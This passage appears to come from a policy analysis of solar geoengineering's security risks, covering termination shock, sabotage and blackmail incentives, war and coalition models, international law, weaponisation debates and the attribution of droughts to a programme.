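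*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that termination shock, the rapid return of masked warming, would occur only if a programme producing a large amount of cooling stopped suddenly and did not resume for many months or longer.

The length of the gap matters because the warming would build gradually. About 92 per cent of the particles would still be in the stratosphere after a month, and half would take more than eight months to leave. The ocean and land also take time to warm. In climate models, a sudden jump in carbon dioxide produces about 7 per cent of its eventual warming within a month, a quarter within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century.

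Combining these figures gives a rough timetable for the rebound. It assumes that the cooling had taken full effect before the flights stopped.

| Time since the last flight | Particles remaining | Warming if 0.4°C was masked | Warming if 2°C was masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 0.01°C | 0.04°C |
| 6 months | 61% | 0.02°C | 0.1°C |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.05°C | 0.2°C |
| 2 years | 14% | 0.1°C | 0.5°C |
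| 5 years | 1% | 0.2°C | 0.8°C |
| 10 years | None | 0.2°C | 1.0°C |

Warming from new emissions, currently about 0.25°C a decade, would come on top of this. If flights resumed at full strength within six months, the temperature would hardly have changed. Cloud brightening would have to resume much sooner, because its particles last only days.

Published model results often look worse than the timetable above. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites simulations from 2007 to 2011 in which temperatures rise about 2°C a decade. In the timetable, stopping a programme that masked 2°C would cause warming at that pace for the first couple of years. Sustaining it for a decade would take about 4°C of masked warming. Parker and Irvine point out that most such studies assume very high emissions, enough cooling to prevent all further warming, and an instant and permanent stop. The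 studies show how bad a termination shock could be but don't estimate its likelihood.

Scientists have not agreed on how fast warming must be to count as a shock. Parker and Irvine suggest an extra 0.2°C a decade, which is about the fastest warming in an optimistic scenario for emissions cuts. Half of the eventual warming would arrive within a decade of a sudden stop, so a programme could mask about 0.4°C without its sudden end exceeding that rate. A larger programme could still end safely if its operator phased it out slowly. At 0.2°C a decade, removing each degree of cooling would take 50 years.

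### Early and late attacks

A programme that added 0.5°C of cooling each decade, the pace Horton and colleagues studied, would take eight years to reach 0.4°C. Until then, an opponent could stop it without causing a termination shock. The operator would also have fewer planes to protect, and other countries would have had less time to grow dependent on the cooling. An opponent willing to use force would therefore have good reason to do so early, perhaps before the first flight.

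Decades into a programme, stopping it would also expose the opponent's own climate to a sudden change. Country B in the earlier worked example would like the planet 0.25°C warmer but has to live with 1.5°C of cooling. Ten years after a halt, about half of that cooling would have gone, and B's payoff would have improved from −3.06 to −1.00. But this payoff depends only on how far the temperature is from the one B wants, not on how fast it changes. With warming from new emissions included, the planet would have warmed by about 1°C in those ten years, four times the current pace.

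Russia would have little time to reinforce buildings and pipelines on thawing permafrost, and hot countries that buy its exports could suffer serious harm. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* also mentions that a termination shock could collapse the Atlantic current system or release more carbon from permafrost. The current carries heat to northern Europe, so its collapse could bring colder winters to a country that had wanted milder ones.

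Even a state that likes gradual warming could be badly hurt if the heat returned suddenly. If it wanted to end a mature programme, it would usually do better to demand a slow phase-out than to use force or sabotage. Parker and Irvine compare such a state to people who opposed building a nuclear plant near their homes but would still not want it to close by melting down.

Some governments might attack anyway. A government might believe that the cooling had caused a drought worse than any rebound, or doubt that the operator would keep a promise to phase the programme out. It might also expect other countries to restart the flights at a lower level, which would reduce the cooling without much of a shock.

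### Why a lasting halt would be difficult

Parker and Irvine conclude that termination shock is much less likely than earlier writers assumed. A large programme would use hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields around the world, so a physical attack would have to disable most of them at about the same time. A cyberattack might conceivably disable the whole system at once. Even then, somebody would have months to repair the fleet or launch a spare one.

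The attacker would also have to stop every other capable country from taking over. They would have a strong motive to do so, because the rebound in temperatures would harm them too. If several of these countries kept spare planes, no single government could end the cooling if the others wanted it to continue.

The money would probably not run out either. Parker and Irvine assumed that a very large programme would cost $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. If the 20 largest economies shared the bill, world output would have to fall by more than 90 per cent before the cost exceeded 1 per cent of their remaining output. China or the United States could lose 70 per cent of its economy and still pay alone within the same limit. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 per cent.

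Lehmann also assumes that dividing a programme among countries makes it safer. In his treaty model, the risk from each country's contribution rises with the square of its size. If one country supplies 2 units of cooling, the risk is 4 units, but if two countries supply 1 unit each, the total risk is 2. He adds that countries would be reluctant to leave the whole programme to one partner, which could then set the temperature by itself.

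All this applies to a programme that governments have deliberately made robust. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that governments might not do this, citing the failed flood defences in New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant's inadequate protection against a tsunami. Malm (2022), in *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, questions the broader "rationalist-optimist" case for geoengineering, in which aircraft protect the planet from the worst heat while society deals with the causes. Parker and Irvine assume only that governments would avoid "wanton irrationality", not that they would be perfectly rational, but even this assumption would have to hold for as long as the cooling lasted.

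The spare planes are the weakest part of the argument. A fleet takes 10 to 20 years to build, so nobody could build a replacement in the few months after an attack. Some country would have to pay for planes that mostly sat idle, and each might hope that another would do it. A large economy with a lot to lose might pay alone, for the same reason that a free driver would pay for the original programme. If the technology turned out to be much more expensive or difficult than Parker and Irvine assumed, fewer countries could keep a spare fleet. Even a partial backup would help, though, because replacing half of the lost cooling would roughly halve the rebound.

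A free driver's programme might also have little support from other countries. In Parker and Irvine's most reassuring case, a few powerful countries agree to deploy, whereas a country acting alone might concentrate its planes at a few bases and share little of its technology. If its programme were stopped, other governments might resume the cooling only at the level they preferred, or only for long enough to phase it out.

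Giving more countries the ability to resume the cooling would also let more of them increase it. Making a programme resilient to sabotage would help prevent a termination shock, but would also make a free driver's programme harder for the people it harmed to stop. Parker and Irvine accept that a minority of countries, or even a majority, might suffer serious damage and be unable to stop the programme, particularly if they were poor.

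### When another disaster stops the cooling

Baum and colleagues describe a "double catastrophe" in which the cooling ends although nobody wants it to. A pandemic, nuclear war or other disaster destroys society's ability to continue the injections, and the survivors then face the returning heat.

Baum and colleagues are mainly concerned about food. After a pandemic that killed much of humanity and ended long-distance trade, survivors would probably depend on local farming, with dwindling supplies of fuel and fertiliser. Many might manage, since people have farmed by hand for most of history. But if the climate changed quickly from year to year, farmers might not know which crops to plant or have the right seeds. The researchers could not rule out human extinction, although they describe this part of their work as exploratory.

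In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would first cool the planet sharply. Temperatures would then rise rapidly as the smoke and the remaining SAI particles cleared.

How large a disaster it would take to stop the cooling depends on who runs the programme. A local epidemic or economic collapse could end a programme run by one country, but the rest of the world would be largely intact and could restart it. Stopping a programme run by a broad coalition would take a disaster worse than either world war. Such a programme would fail less often, but it could last longer and mask more warming, so its failure would do more damage.

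Baum and colleagues recommend comparing the chance that civilisation ends permanently with SAI and without it. The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a disaster large enough to stop a broad coalition has a 2 per cent chance of happening this century, and a one in ten chance of permanently ending advanced civilisation if it does. If the rebound raised that second chance to two in ten, SAI would add 0.2 percentage points to the risk. That would be worth accepting if SAI also removed a 0.5-point risk that warming itself would end civilisation, but not if it removed only a 0.1-point risk.

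Parker and Irvine agree that a double catastrophe is possible but note that SAI is not unusual in this, since a global disaster would also interrupt farming and health care. They report that Barrett has questioned how much suffering a rebound would add to a nuclear war. The added harm might well be smaller than Baum and colleagues fear if few people survived the war, and greater if many survived but could barely feed themselves.

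The cooling might itself help cause the disaster that stops it. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, a coalition of countries in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa starts SAI, and Russia objects because it expects to benefit from warmer temperatures. The dispute contributes to a major war, which stops the cooling.

### Blackmail

Sabotage would be most attractive early in a programme, but threatening it could gain the most later, when the operator had more to lose. Suppose a lasting halt would mean a loss of 100 units for the operator and 20 for the blackmailer, who demands a concession worth 5. The blackmailer would be foolish to carry out the threat, but the operator can't be sure that it won't. If the operator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will, refusing means an expected loss of 10 units, so conceding 5 looks better.

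If the operator instead had a spare fleet that could resume flights within months, an attack would cause a loss of only 10 units. The expected loss would fall to 1 unit, and the operator would refuse the demand. A backup could therefore be useful even if nobody ever attacked. The operator would also have reason to refuse because a government that gave in once could expect more demands.

Blackmail would also be harder to hide than sabotage, for which an attacker can deny responsibility. A blackmailer has to let its target know who wants the concession, so it would be the obvious suspect if anything then happened to the aircraft.

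An operator with the only fleet could also threaten to stop flying unless other countries gave it money or political support. A very hot country would suffer badly if it stopped, so others might doubt the threat and refuse. A country with a milder climate that had started the programme for prestige could make the threat more convincingly. Spare capacity in other countries would again be the best protection.

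### When war looks better than a climate clash

Bas and Mahajan add war to the choice between cooling and warming. Bas and Mahajan (2019), in *How Geoengineering Can Produce a “Tug-of-War” Over the Climate*, describe an earlier version of their model in which two countries with different preferred temperatures make their choices in this order:

1. Each country decides whether to fight, before anyone has deployed anything.
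2. If neither fights, both choose at the same time how much to cool or warm the planet.
3. If either fights, there is a war, which each country has a given chance of winning. The winner then sets the temperature alone, and the loser can no longer intervene.

War is costly, and both countries would rather reach the same result without it. But if their preferences are far apart and neither fights, they end up in a climate clash. A country with a chance p of winning will fight if

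p × (payoff if it wins) + (1 − p) × (payoff if it loses) − cost of war > payoff in the clash

The earlier worked example shows how this could happen. In the clash, A gets −6.31 and B gets −3.31. If A wins a war, it cools the planet by 1.5°C on its own, which gives A −1.69 and B −3.06. If B wins, it warms the planet by about 0.17°C, which gives A −5.84 and B −0.02. The table shows the largest losses from fighting each country would accept.

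| A's chance of winning | Highest cost A would accept | Highest cost B would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 3.6 | 1.0 |

Either country can start a war, so if each is equally likely to win, war breaks out when A expects less than 2.5 units of harm from fighting or B expects less than 1.8. If fighting did no harm, both countries would rather lose a war than take part in the clash, because the clash is so wasteful.

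Both countries would still do better with a treaty. The deployment treaty described earlier gives A −1.95 and B −1.40, while a war that cost nothing and that either side was equally likely to win would give them −3.76 and −1.54. According to Bas and Mahajan, a treaty is difficult because neither country can credibly promise to limit its own intervention.

A major war over the temperature would probably seldom be worth its cost. Based on Heyen and colleagues' real-world estimates, one unit is worth roughly $9 billion a year, so A would accept a war that cost it up to about $23 billion for each year the result lasted. A war between major powers could cost many times that, even without nuclear weapons. A limited strike might look cheap enough, but the government ordering it could not be sure it would stay limited.

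The threat of war can also help prevent conflict. As in Lehmann's model, countries that deal with each other indefinitely may keep to an agreement because they fear punishment, which here could be either a war or a clash. In *Essays on Political Responses to Climate Change Mitigation, Geoengineering, and Adaptation*, Mahajan (2022) finds that this threat may hold back deployment but that the resulting cooperation is fragile. Because temperatures vary naturally, a country might cheat without being caught or be punished wrongly. Cheating would be hardest to detect if it were a small increase in the dose or a secret release of a warming gas.

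In the model, countries decide whether to fight before anyone deploys, so it describes a war to prevent a programme better than an attack on one already running. It leaves out the rebound in temperature that B would also have to live with if it defeated A after decades of cooling. It also assumes that the loser is permanently out of action, but a real country could rebuild its fleet or find an ally to take over. Both omissions make war look more attractive than it would be.

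### Security threats and the law on force

Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, argue that governments might use force even without the kind of calculation in Bas and Mahajan's model. Many already treat climate change as a national security threat because it affects food, water and migration. A programme that disrupted a monsoon could have similar effects, and the affected government would have a specific actor to blame. The risk of termination shock would also be a threat, and it would grow the longer the programme ran.

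SRM360's *SRM & Security* (2026) describes how cooling could reduce some of the climate damage that makes conflict more likely, but might also create tensions or worsen existing ones. Governments could therefore see the same programme as a danger or as protection, depending on how each expected its own climate to change.

Martin and Moore expect opponents to begin with diplomacy and legal complaints, then go to the United Nations Security Council and impose sanctions. If none of that worked, some governments might consider the threat serious enough to justify force. Martin and Moore argue that the risk of war is significant, though not that war would be inevitable, and that people debating SAI have paid too little attention to this risk.

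International law generally prohibits one state from using force against another. The two well-established exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack.

*Geoengineering and the Use of Force* describes a scenario in which India announces a programme that will start in two months and run for an initial year. Other countries might argue that India is breaking its duty not to harm them, while India could reply that its purpose is peaceful and that it is protecting its people from climate change. The Security Council could authorise force only if it found at least a threat to international peace. The Council has interpreted that phrase broadly, and in 2014 applied it to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

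But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. The four best-equipped countries on Horton and colleagues' list (the United States, China, France and Russia) are all permanent members, so the Council could not authorise force against any of them without that country's consent. It could act against India only if no permanent member vetoed the resolution.

Self-defence would be hard to argue. Releasing particles to cool the planet is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, even if it causes a drought elsewhere, and the victim might struggle to prove what caused the drought. Bombing an airbase to stop the flights would look very much like an armed attack and could give the operator a right to defend itself. The law, as usually understood, would therefore give little support to a country that attacked an SAI programme without the Council's approval.

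Martin and Moore doubt that this would stop anyone. They argue that governments have weakened the rules over several decades by claiming a right to use force against other supposedly new threats. A state that felt endangered by SAI could cite those cases as precedents. Its legal argument might be poor but still satisfy its own public and allies.

They are probably right that the law alone would be a weak restraint. But they also describe SAI as technically feasible for many countries, when far fewer could build a suitable fleet and few of those would be easy targets. Of the ten countries that Horton and colleagues identified, six, including India, have nuclear weapons, and three more (Germany, Canada and Japan) are US allies.

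However, alliances might not protect the whole programme. *Potential Security Implications of Climate Intervention Technologies for NATO* notes that NATO's promise of collective defence applies only to Europe and the North Atlantic. That promise would probably not cover an attack on airfields that a member was using in the southern hemisphere.

An opponent that feared retaliation would have reason to prefer covert sabotage or a cyberattack to an air strike, because it could try to delay the programme while denying involvement. This would be much easier while the fleet was still being built. But accidents and technical failures would be common in a new fleet, and the operator might wrongly blame a rival for one.

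## Hostile deployment and blame for bad weather

In the models discussed so far, each country chooses a temperature for its own benefit, and any harm to others is a side effect. A government might instead use solar geoengineering to hurt a rival. Researchers disagree about whether that is realistic, partly because they define "weapon" differently. Governments could also blame a programme for floods and droughts it did not cause, which could be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm.

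### Cloud seeding in Vietnam and the treaty that followed

Armed forces have already tried to use the weather against an enemy. In Operation Popeye, from 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds to increase rainfall over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a supply line for communist forces in South Vietnam. Cloud seeding means releasing a chemical such as silver iodide into clouds that might already produce rain. According to Horton, in SRM360's *Could SRM Be Weaponised?*, the results were mixed, but the operation caused an outcry when it became public in 1972.

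Möller and Young (2026) write in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* that in 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty whose first draft would in effect have banned solar geoengineering. The United States insisted on weaker wording, and in 1977 countries signed the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD).

ENMOD prohibits its members from manipulating natural processes for military or other hostile purposes to damage another member, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Any one of the three is enough. Under its terms, the treaty does not hinder peaceful uses.

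A government that used SAI to cause a drought in another member country would break ENMOD. A free driver that caused the same drought while trying to cool its own territory probably would not, because its purpose was peaceful. Whether a deployment breaks the treaty depends on intent, which would be very hard to prove. Members can consult each other about a suspected breach. Möller and Young note an argument that members will have to revisit this procedure to decide which climate interventions count as hostile.

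### Why SAI would make a poor weapon

Horton argues that a useful weapon has to produce a particular effect at a particular place and time, and that SAI could not do this. The particles would affect the attacker and its allies as well as the enemy, and they would last too long for the attacker to strike briefly or call off an attack that was going wrong.

SAI would also change the climate rather than the weather on a given day. It might make floods more likely in some region, but no general could count on it to flood a particular road in a particular week. Horton compares SAI to poison gas, which armies rarely use because the wind can blow it back over their own troops.

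Other forms of solar geoengineering could be more local. Brightening sea clouds, or thinning the high, wispy clouds that trap heat, could affect areas only kilometres across for a few days. But these methods work only where suitable clouds exist, and they could change the weather thousands of kilometres away in ways that are hard to predict.

This case rests on physical evidence, including how sulfur from Pinatubo spread, and is the best-supported part of the debate. It rules out SAI as a substitute for a bomb, but not slow harm to a large region. In SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026), the political scientist Elizabeth Chalecki suggests that a state might try to put a rival's part of the world at an environmental disadvantage over several years. Climate models are not yet precise enough to show whether a state could do this. If they did predict harm, she expects military planners to consider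 how to use that harm against their rivals.

### Threats and relative harm

Möller and Young object that governments have never required weapons to be precise. Governments have built nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, none of which affects only its target. A state can also use a technology as a weapon by threatening to use or withhold it, as some states do when they control access to uranium enrichment.

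Horton accepts that a state could use SAI to gain an advantage, for instance by threatening to stop a programme and let the warming return. He calls this weaponisation only in a figurative sense and would rather avoid the word, because it suggests military uses that don't exist and encourages governments to treat each other as enemies. He disagrees with Möller and Young more about the term than about what a government could do.

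Threats to use SAI are only partly comparable to nuclear threats. A nuclear threat is frightening because the damage would be immediate and certain. Harm from SAI would build up over years, which would give the target time to find allies, impose sanctions or try to cancel the cooling. A threat to stop a mature programme would be more serious, since the rebound in temperature is easier to predict. ENMOD would be little help against such a threat, because it covers hostile use and does not mention threats.

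Möller and Young also doubt that fear of hurting itself would always restrain a government. They point to 1983, when reflected sunlight triggered a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report an attack. The incident shows that a state can come close to a disastrous decision by mistake, but it is weaker evidence that a state would deliberately choose a policy that damaged its own climate.

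A government might still accept some damage if its rival suffered more. In the earlier worked example, country A wants the planet 2.25°C cooler, country B wants it 0.25°C warmer, and A cools by 1.5°C on its own. Now suppose A also counts a share, w, of B's loss as a gain. It then maximises

A's payoff − w × B's payoff

which leads it to cool by (4.5 + 0.5w)/(3 − 2w) degrees.

| Share of B's loss that A counts as a gain | A cools by | A's own payoff | B's payoff |
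|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5°C | −1.69 | −3.06 |
| A quarter | 1.85°C | −1.87 | −4.41 |
| Half | 2.4°C | −2.84 | −6.89 |

In the second row, A gives up about 0.2 units to make B lose an extra 1.35. But B could not tell from the amount of cooling that A meant to harm it, because a country with no wish to harm anyone would also cool by 1.85°C if it wanted the planet about 2.8°C cooler. B could therefore mistake hostile deployment for an ordinary free driver's programme, or the reverse.

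### A scenario about Russia

*Unnatural Disasters*, a 2025 commentary by Matt Ince for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the most specific warning about hostile use. Ince suggests that Russia might secretly use solar geoengineering in the coming decade to cause droughts or floods in Europe.

Ince's evidence is about other kinds of sabotage. A report he contributed to lists more than 200 suspected Russian operations in Europe between 2014 and 2024, including arson, cut power cables and GPS jamming, with 86 per cent of them from early 2022 onwards. He argues that as European countries get better at stopping these operations, Moscow may look for new ones, and that solar geoengineering might appeal because it is fairly cheap, legally ambiguous and easy to deny. He considers this unlikely in the short term and says there appears to be no public evidence that the Kremlin has planned or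 even considered it.

Keeping an effective operation secret would be very hard. Even a tenth of a degree of global cooling would take a fleet that other countries would notice, and an operation small enough to hide would be too small to cause a drought. The particles would spread over Russia too.

Ince's other suggestion is more plausible. He notes that people are already so anxious about the technology that a hostile state could cause disruption without changing the climate. A token release, or a rumour of one, might be enough.

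In June 2025 the Telegraph reported that British ministers were preparing for hostile use, citing a letter from the climate minister, Kerry McCarthy. In the letter, which the Jerusalem Post quotes, McCarthy wrote that the government needed to understand the risks of methods that might be deployed by "an independent or third-party actor". In *Britain warned UK's enemies could weaponise WEATHER using sun dimming technology*, Bunn (2025) wrote for GB News that McCarthy had spoken of risks from hostile countries, but the quoted lines do not mention any.

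McCarthy, the minister, explained the policy to MPs a week later, saying that Britain had no plans to deploy solar geoengineering but needed to know "what would happen if other people chose to" (Parallel Parliament, *Geo-engineering and the Environment*, 2025). Britain would need to know that even if a friendly country were only trying to cool itself. McCarthy's statements show that Britain takes deployment by others seriously, but they are not evidence that any government is planning an attack.

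### What security professionals expected

Climate scientists have done most of the research on solar geoengineering, and they tend to ask how well it would limit warming. In *Scientific models versus power politics*, Corry, McLaren and Kornbech (2024) studied how people who work on national security see it. They interviewed 19 such people, including military advisers, retired officers and academics from the United States, Canada, Britain, Denmark and Russia, as well as NATO officials. They also took notes at eight workshops where security professionals and officials discussed SAI.

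The sample was small, and the researchers found interviewees mainly through contacts in Arctic security. They interviewed nobody from China or from the hot, poor countries with the most to gain from cooling. Many interviewees knew little about the subject beforehand and were reacting to the researchers' short description. The study is good evidence of how some security professionals first respond to the idea, but not a basis for predicting what their governments would do.

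The interviewees saw cooling mainly as a source of power over others, whereas climate researchers often describe it as a public good. One British interviewee had no doubt that a country able to control another's weather could blackmail it. SAI would not give anyone that kind of control, so some of this fear was based on a misunderstanding, but officials who shared it might still act on it.

Better science might not reassure the interviewees either. They would worry about a more usable weapon if scientists learned to control the effects closely, and about instability if the effects stayed unpredictable.

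The interviewees also expected distrust of other countries to be a stronger reason for developing the technology than the wish for a particular temperature, which is the motive assumed in most climate research and in the free-driver models. They generally expected a country other than their own to move first. Russian interviewees, who spoke before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, thought it would be the United States, while some others thought it would be Russia. Most expected countries to restrain each other through threats rather than shared rules. Interviewees often brought up counter-geoengineering unprompted.

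Some also disagreed with Parker and Irvine about termination shock. They thought a state might accept the damage a sudden halt would do to its own climate if threatening one gave it enough leverage.

The interviewees worried that opponents would exploit any remaining uncertainty to spread false stories, and that further studies would not necessarily stop them. Climate researchers, by contrast, tend to assume that more research will reduce the danger by reducing uncertainty.

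The interviewees were still not keen to use the technology. One American said that scientists in war games turn to geoengineering early, while military participants avoid it until climate damage has become a serious security problem.

### Other reasons to deploy

In *It's Not the Climate, Stupid*, McLaren argues that researchers have paid too little attention to governments and companies that might deploy solar geoengineering for reasons unrelated to the climate. Make Sunsets already releases sulfur dioxide to sell cooling credits. An oil-exporting country might support cooling so it could keep selling oil. McLaren notes that Saudi Arabia already promotes carbon removal as a way to extend the use of fossil fuels.

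McLaren's military examples are more speculative. A government might want to refreeze permafrost so that its forces could operate on it, or to weaken an enemy's strategic position. It might also build sunshades in space partly to dominate the orbits around Earth. Climate modellers often regard space mirrors as one of the more controllable methods, but some security analysts see them as a route to military supremacy.

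If motives like these mattered, a country's preferred temperature would be a poor guide to its behaviour. A cool country with a lot of oil might back a programme that harmed its own farmers. A country might also build the aircraft only to deter others and never use them.

McLaren also describes an exercise in which participants wrote stories about the future together, one episode at a time. In one story, speculators trade so many unregulated cooling credits that the planet becomes too cold and exposed to a large termination shock. In another, several groups use different methods at once without coordinating. The organisers had encouraged participants to imagine catastrophes, so the stories can reveal risks that models leave out but not how likely those risks are.

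This kind of research could be risky. McLaren compares it to experiments that make viruses more dangerous to learn how to fight them. Studies of how a badly designed programme could do harm might help somebody design one. If armed forces kept the results secret, other governments and the public would become more suspicious. McLaren concludes that the research should continue under careful oversight and as openly as possible.

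Foreign-policy and defence institutes became more interested in these questions in autumn 2026. Ifri's October memo for the European Union covered the geopolitical effects of SAI as well as the climate risks. That month, the French institute IRIS and the Observatoire Défense et Climat published a report on what the technology could mean for defence. According to the Planetary Security Initiative's *From a climate tool to an instrument of power* (2026), the report warns that private companies are gaining influence and tying solar geoengineering to a wider campaign for faster technological progress.

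Lazard's collection for Carnegie, published in November, focuses on the states and industries that might develop, use or govern the technology, rather than on simplified strategic dilemmas. In *Weather sovereignty*, Kelkar (2026) reported for Asia Times that Washington and Beijing were beginning to treat changes to the atmosphere as a national security issue.

Treating a technology as a security matter can make conflict more likely, even if no state plans to attack another with it. *Avoiding Atmospheric Anarchy* (Morrissey 2024) describes a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like a threat to another. If China studied SAI to prepare for American deployment, the United States might see the start of a Chinese programme and speed up its own work. Möller and Young report an early sign of this thinking in US congressional hearings on solar geoengineering, where questions were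 often about whether rival powers were researching it rather than whether it could help the climate.

### From a drought to an accusation

A programme could cause a conflict without harming anyone, if enough people believed that it had. Futerman and Rautenbach (2025), in *Sky Wars*, explain why blame matters so much. Every country has contributed to climate change, so the victims of a drought have no single government to hold responsible. Once one country is deliberately changing the climate, they do. The dispute could develop like this:

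1. A country starts a programme, or others suspect that it has.
2. A severe flood or drought strikes another country.
3. Extreme weather also happens naturally, so nobody can quickly show what caused this event.
4. The victim's government or public blames the country running the programme.
5. The government treats the disaster as a threat to national security and considers responses that it would normally rule out, including force.

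Many disasters would happen during a programme by chance alone. A region with a 5 per cent chance of severe drought each year has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one in a programme's first ten years, even if the programme has no effect on rainfall. If the programme cut the yearly chance to 3 per cent, the ten-year chance would still be 26 per cent. With dozens of such regions around the world, at least one would almost certainly have a drought that it could blame on the programme.

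The early steps have already happened without any large programme. Corry and colleagues report that in 2010 rumours spread in Russia that American "climate weapons" had caused that summer's heatwave and forest fires. In March 2023, Russian media alleged that the United States planned to use solar geoengineering to damage Russian agriculture. The story referred to a White House document that seems to have been a research plan.

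People in democracies have similar suspicions. The Center for Climate and Security (2025) notes that people often falsely blame weather modification for extreme weather. In the British debate, McCarthy had to assure MPs that the white trails behind aircraft were condensation, not part of a secret spraying programme.

The last step is still hypothetical, since none of these rumours led to a war. A government can also make an accusation for domestic reasons without intending to act on it. If it had neglected its reservoirs, for example, it would have good reason to blame a foreign power for a drought. But a real programme would make such accusations far more believable, and the accused country could no longer reply that it had done nothing.

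Armed groups could exploit the same uncertainty. McLaren imagines jihadists in West and Central Africa blaming a drought on American geoengineering to win recruits against governments friendly to the West.

Futerman and Rautenbach describe how counter-geoengineering could lead to war, though they note that some people see it as a way to avoid one. If one country was cooling the planet and another was warming it, flood victims could blame either country, and each country would have reason to accuse the other.

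How much all this adds to the risk of war depends on what would happen without the cooling. When Futerman (2025), in *New Paper*, shared the study with an online discussion group, group member Renaud de Richter rightly asked whether it compared these dangers with the conflicts that climate change alone might cause. A programme could prevent some droughts and still increase the risk of conflict if victims were much more likely to blame a foreign government for the droughts that remained.

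### What scientists could prove

Investigating an accusation would mean answering several questions, some of them much harder than others.

| Question | How well scientists could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is somebody running a large programme? | Well, from the aircraft and the particles |
| Is somebody making small releases? | Poorly, unless they knew where to look |
| Has the programme cooled the planet? | Well, but perhaps only after a decade or more |
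| Has it changed one region's climate? | Poorly for decades |
| Did it cause this flood or drought? | Only as a probability, and only if the models are reliable |

Ince thinks most European intelligence agencies would struggle to detect hostile use or trace it to its source. That is probably true of small releases, but satellites already track the sulfur from medium-sized volcanic eruptions. Those eruptions release about as much sulfur as a programme would need each year for a tenth of a degree of cooling. A government could therefore hardly deny running a large programme, though it could lie about the programme's purpose.

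Linking the programme to a particular disaster would be much harder. Scientists would use climate models to compare how often such events occur with and without the particles. Suppose the programme had raised a region's yearly chance of severe drought from 5 to 10 per cent. Half of the droughts would then be due to the programme, but nobody could tell which ones. The victim could demand compensation for all of them, and the operator could insist that any single drought might have happened anyway.

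It would take a long time to establish even the average effect from observations. Over 20 years, the region would have an average of one severe drought without the programme and two with it. But there would be a 26 per cent chance of two or more even if the programme had done nothing, so two droughts would be weak evidence that it had any effect.

Research can solve only part of this problem. Lazard's collection separates uncertainty caused by differences between climate models, which better models could reduce, from the climate's natural swings, which no model can remove.

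In *Different Takes*, Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations points out that false claims on social media can take hold within hours, while scientists could need a decade or longer to link changes in the climate to a programme. Voters at home who had been promised quick relief from the heat might also notice little change in the first ten years and turn against the programme, even if it was working.

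## Agreements that could hold a shared programme together

Many of the dangers of acting alone would shrink if the countries affected by a programme had agreed to it. But a free driver already gets most of what it wants without an agreement, and there is no world government to make it keep a promise. An agreement would last only if each member expected to do better inside it than outside, or if the others could penalise leaving heavily enough to deter it.

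### A coalition that keeps others out

Agreements to cut emissions struggle to attract members because of free riding. Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, found that members of an agreement to cool the planet might instead turn away countries that could want to join.

In a small example, cooling is free and each country's loss is the square of the difference between the actual temperature and the one it wants. Country A wants 3°C of cooling, B wants 2.6°C and C wants 0.4°C. Any two of them can protect a programme from the third, and the members of a coalition choose the amount of cooling that minimises their combined loss.

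| Who decides | Cooling | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.0°C | 1.00 | 0.36 | 2.56 | 3.92 |
| A and B | 2.8°C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 5.76 | 5.84 |

C would like to join because membership would cut its loss by more than half. A and B have an incentive to refuse, even though the three countries together do worse without C. Once a coalition is strong enough to go ahead, each extra member with different preferences only moves the temperature away from what the others want.

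Ricke and colleagues tested this idea with climate model results for 22 world regions. In the study, the regions chose an amount of cooling once a decade until the 2070s. Kate Ricke later explained in an online discussion group that a coalition could deploy only if it held more than half of the world's power, and that its members could compensate each other according to their own shares of that power. The researchers tried several measures of power, including population, economic output and an index that also counted military strength.

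South Asia was projected to have about 25 per cent of the world's people in the 2070s but only 10 per cent of its economic output. It therefore belongs to a winning coalition of seven regions if population determines power, but six other regions exclude it if output does.

A programme open to every region would spare South Asia about 91 per cent of the damage it would otherwise suffer from climate change. Under an exclusive coalition, it would avoid roughly 94 per cent as a member and 85 per cent as an outsider.

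The difference is small because the model, like other early studies, assumes that every region does best in its present climate. If hot and cold countries disagreed about the best climate as much as some later studies suggest, exclusion would do far more harm. The model also leaves out the cost of deployment. A coalition that had to pay for aircraft might welcome a rich applicant that preferred a slightly different climate.

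An exclusive coalition needs no court or treaty body, because its members' combined power protects it from everyone else. Excluded countries could still sabotage the programme or look for a way to cancel the cooling. Membership could also be unstable. With power measured by population, South Asia is in the winning coalition in only three of the six decades. A government would hesitate to pay for part of a fleet if its partners might drop it ten years later. Ricke agreed that including everyone could look better once governments considered trade, security and these changes in membership.

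More recent work has looked for small coalitions that would also benefit the rest of the world. In *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues (2025) modelled 155 countries and considered coalitions of up to four large countries. Each coalition had to include the United States, China, India or Brazil. In a preliminary analysis of 1,833 scenarios, coalitions centred between the equator and 15° north did best for the world economy, keeping losses in 2100 no higher than if warming were held to 1.5°C by other means.

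That result favours coalitions with members from the global South, but it depends on who can build the planes. Andreoni and colleagues assume that India and Brazil could each develop and deploy SAI independently, although neither has a leading engine maker. They also had not yet established which of these coalitions would last. If the programme would continue without it, a small country could leave and still benefit from the cooling, though it would lose its say over how much cooling there is. The United States or China could leave and start a programme of its own.

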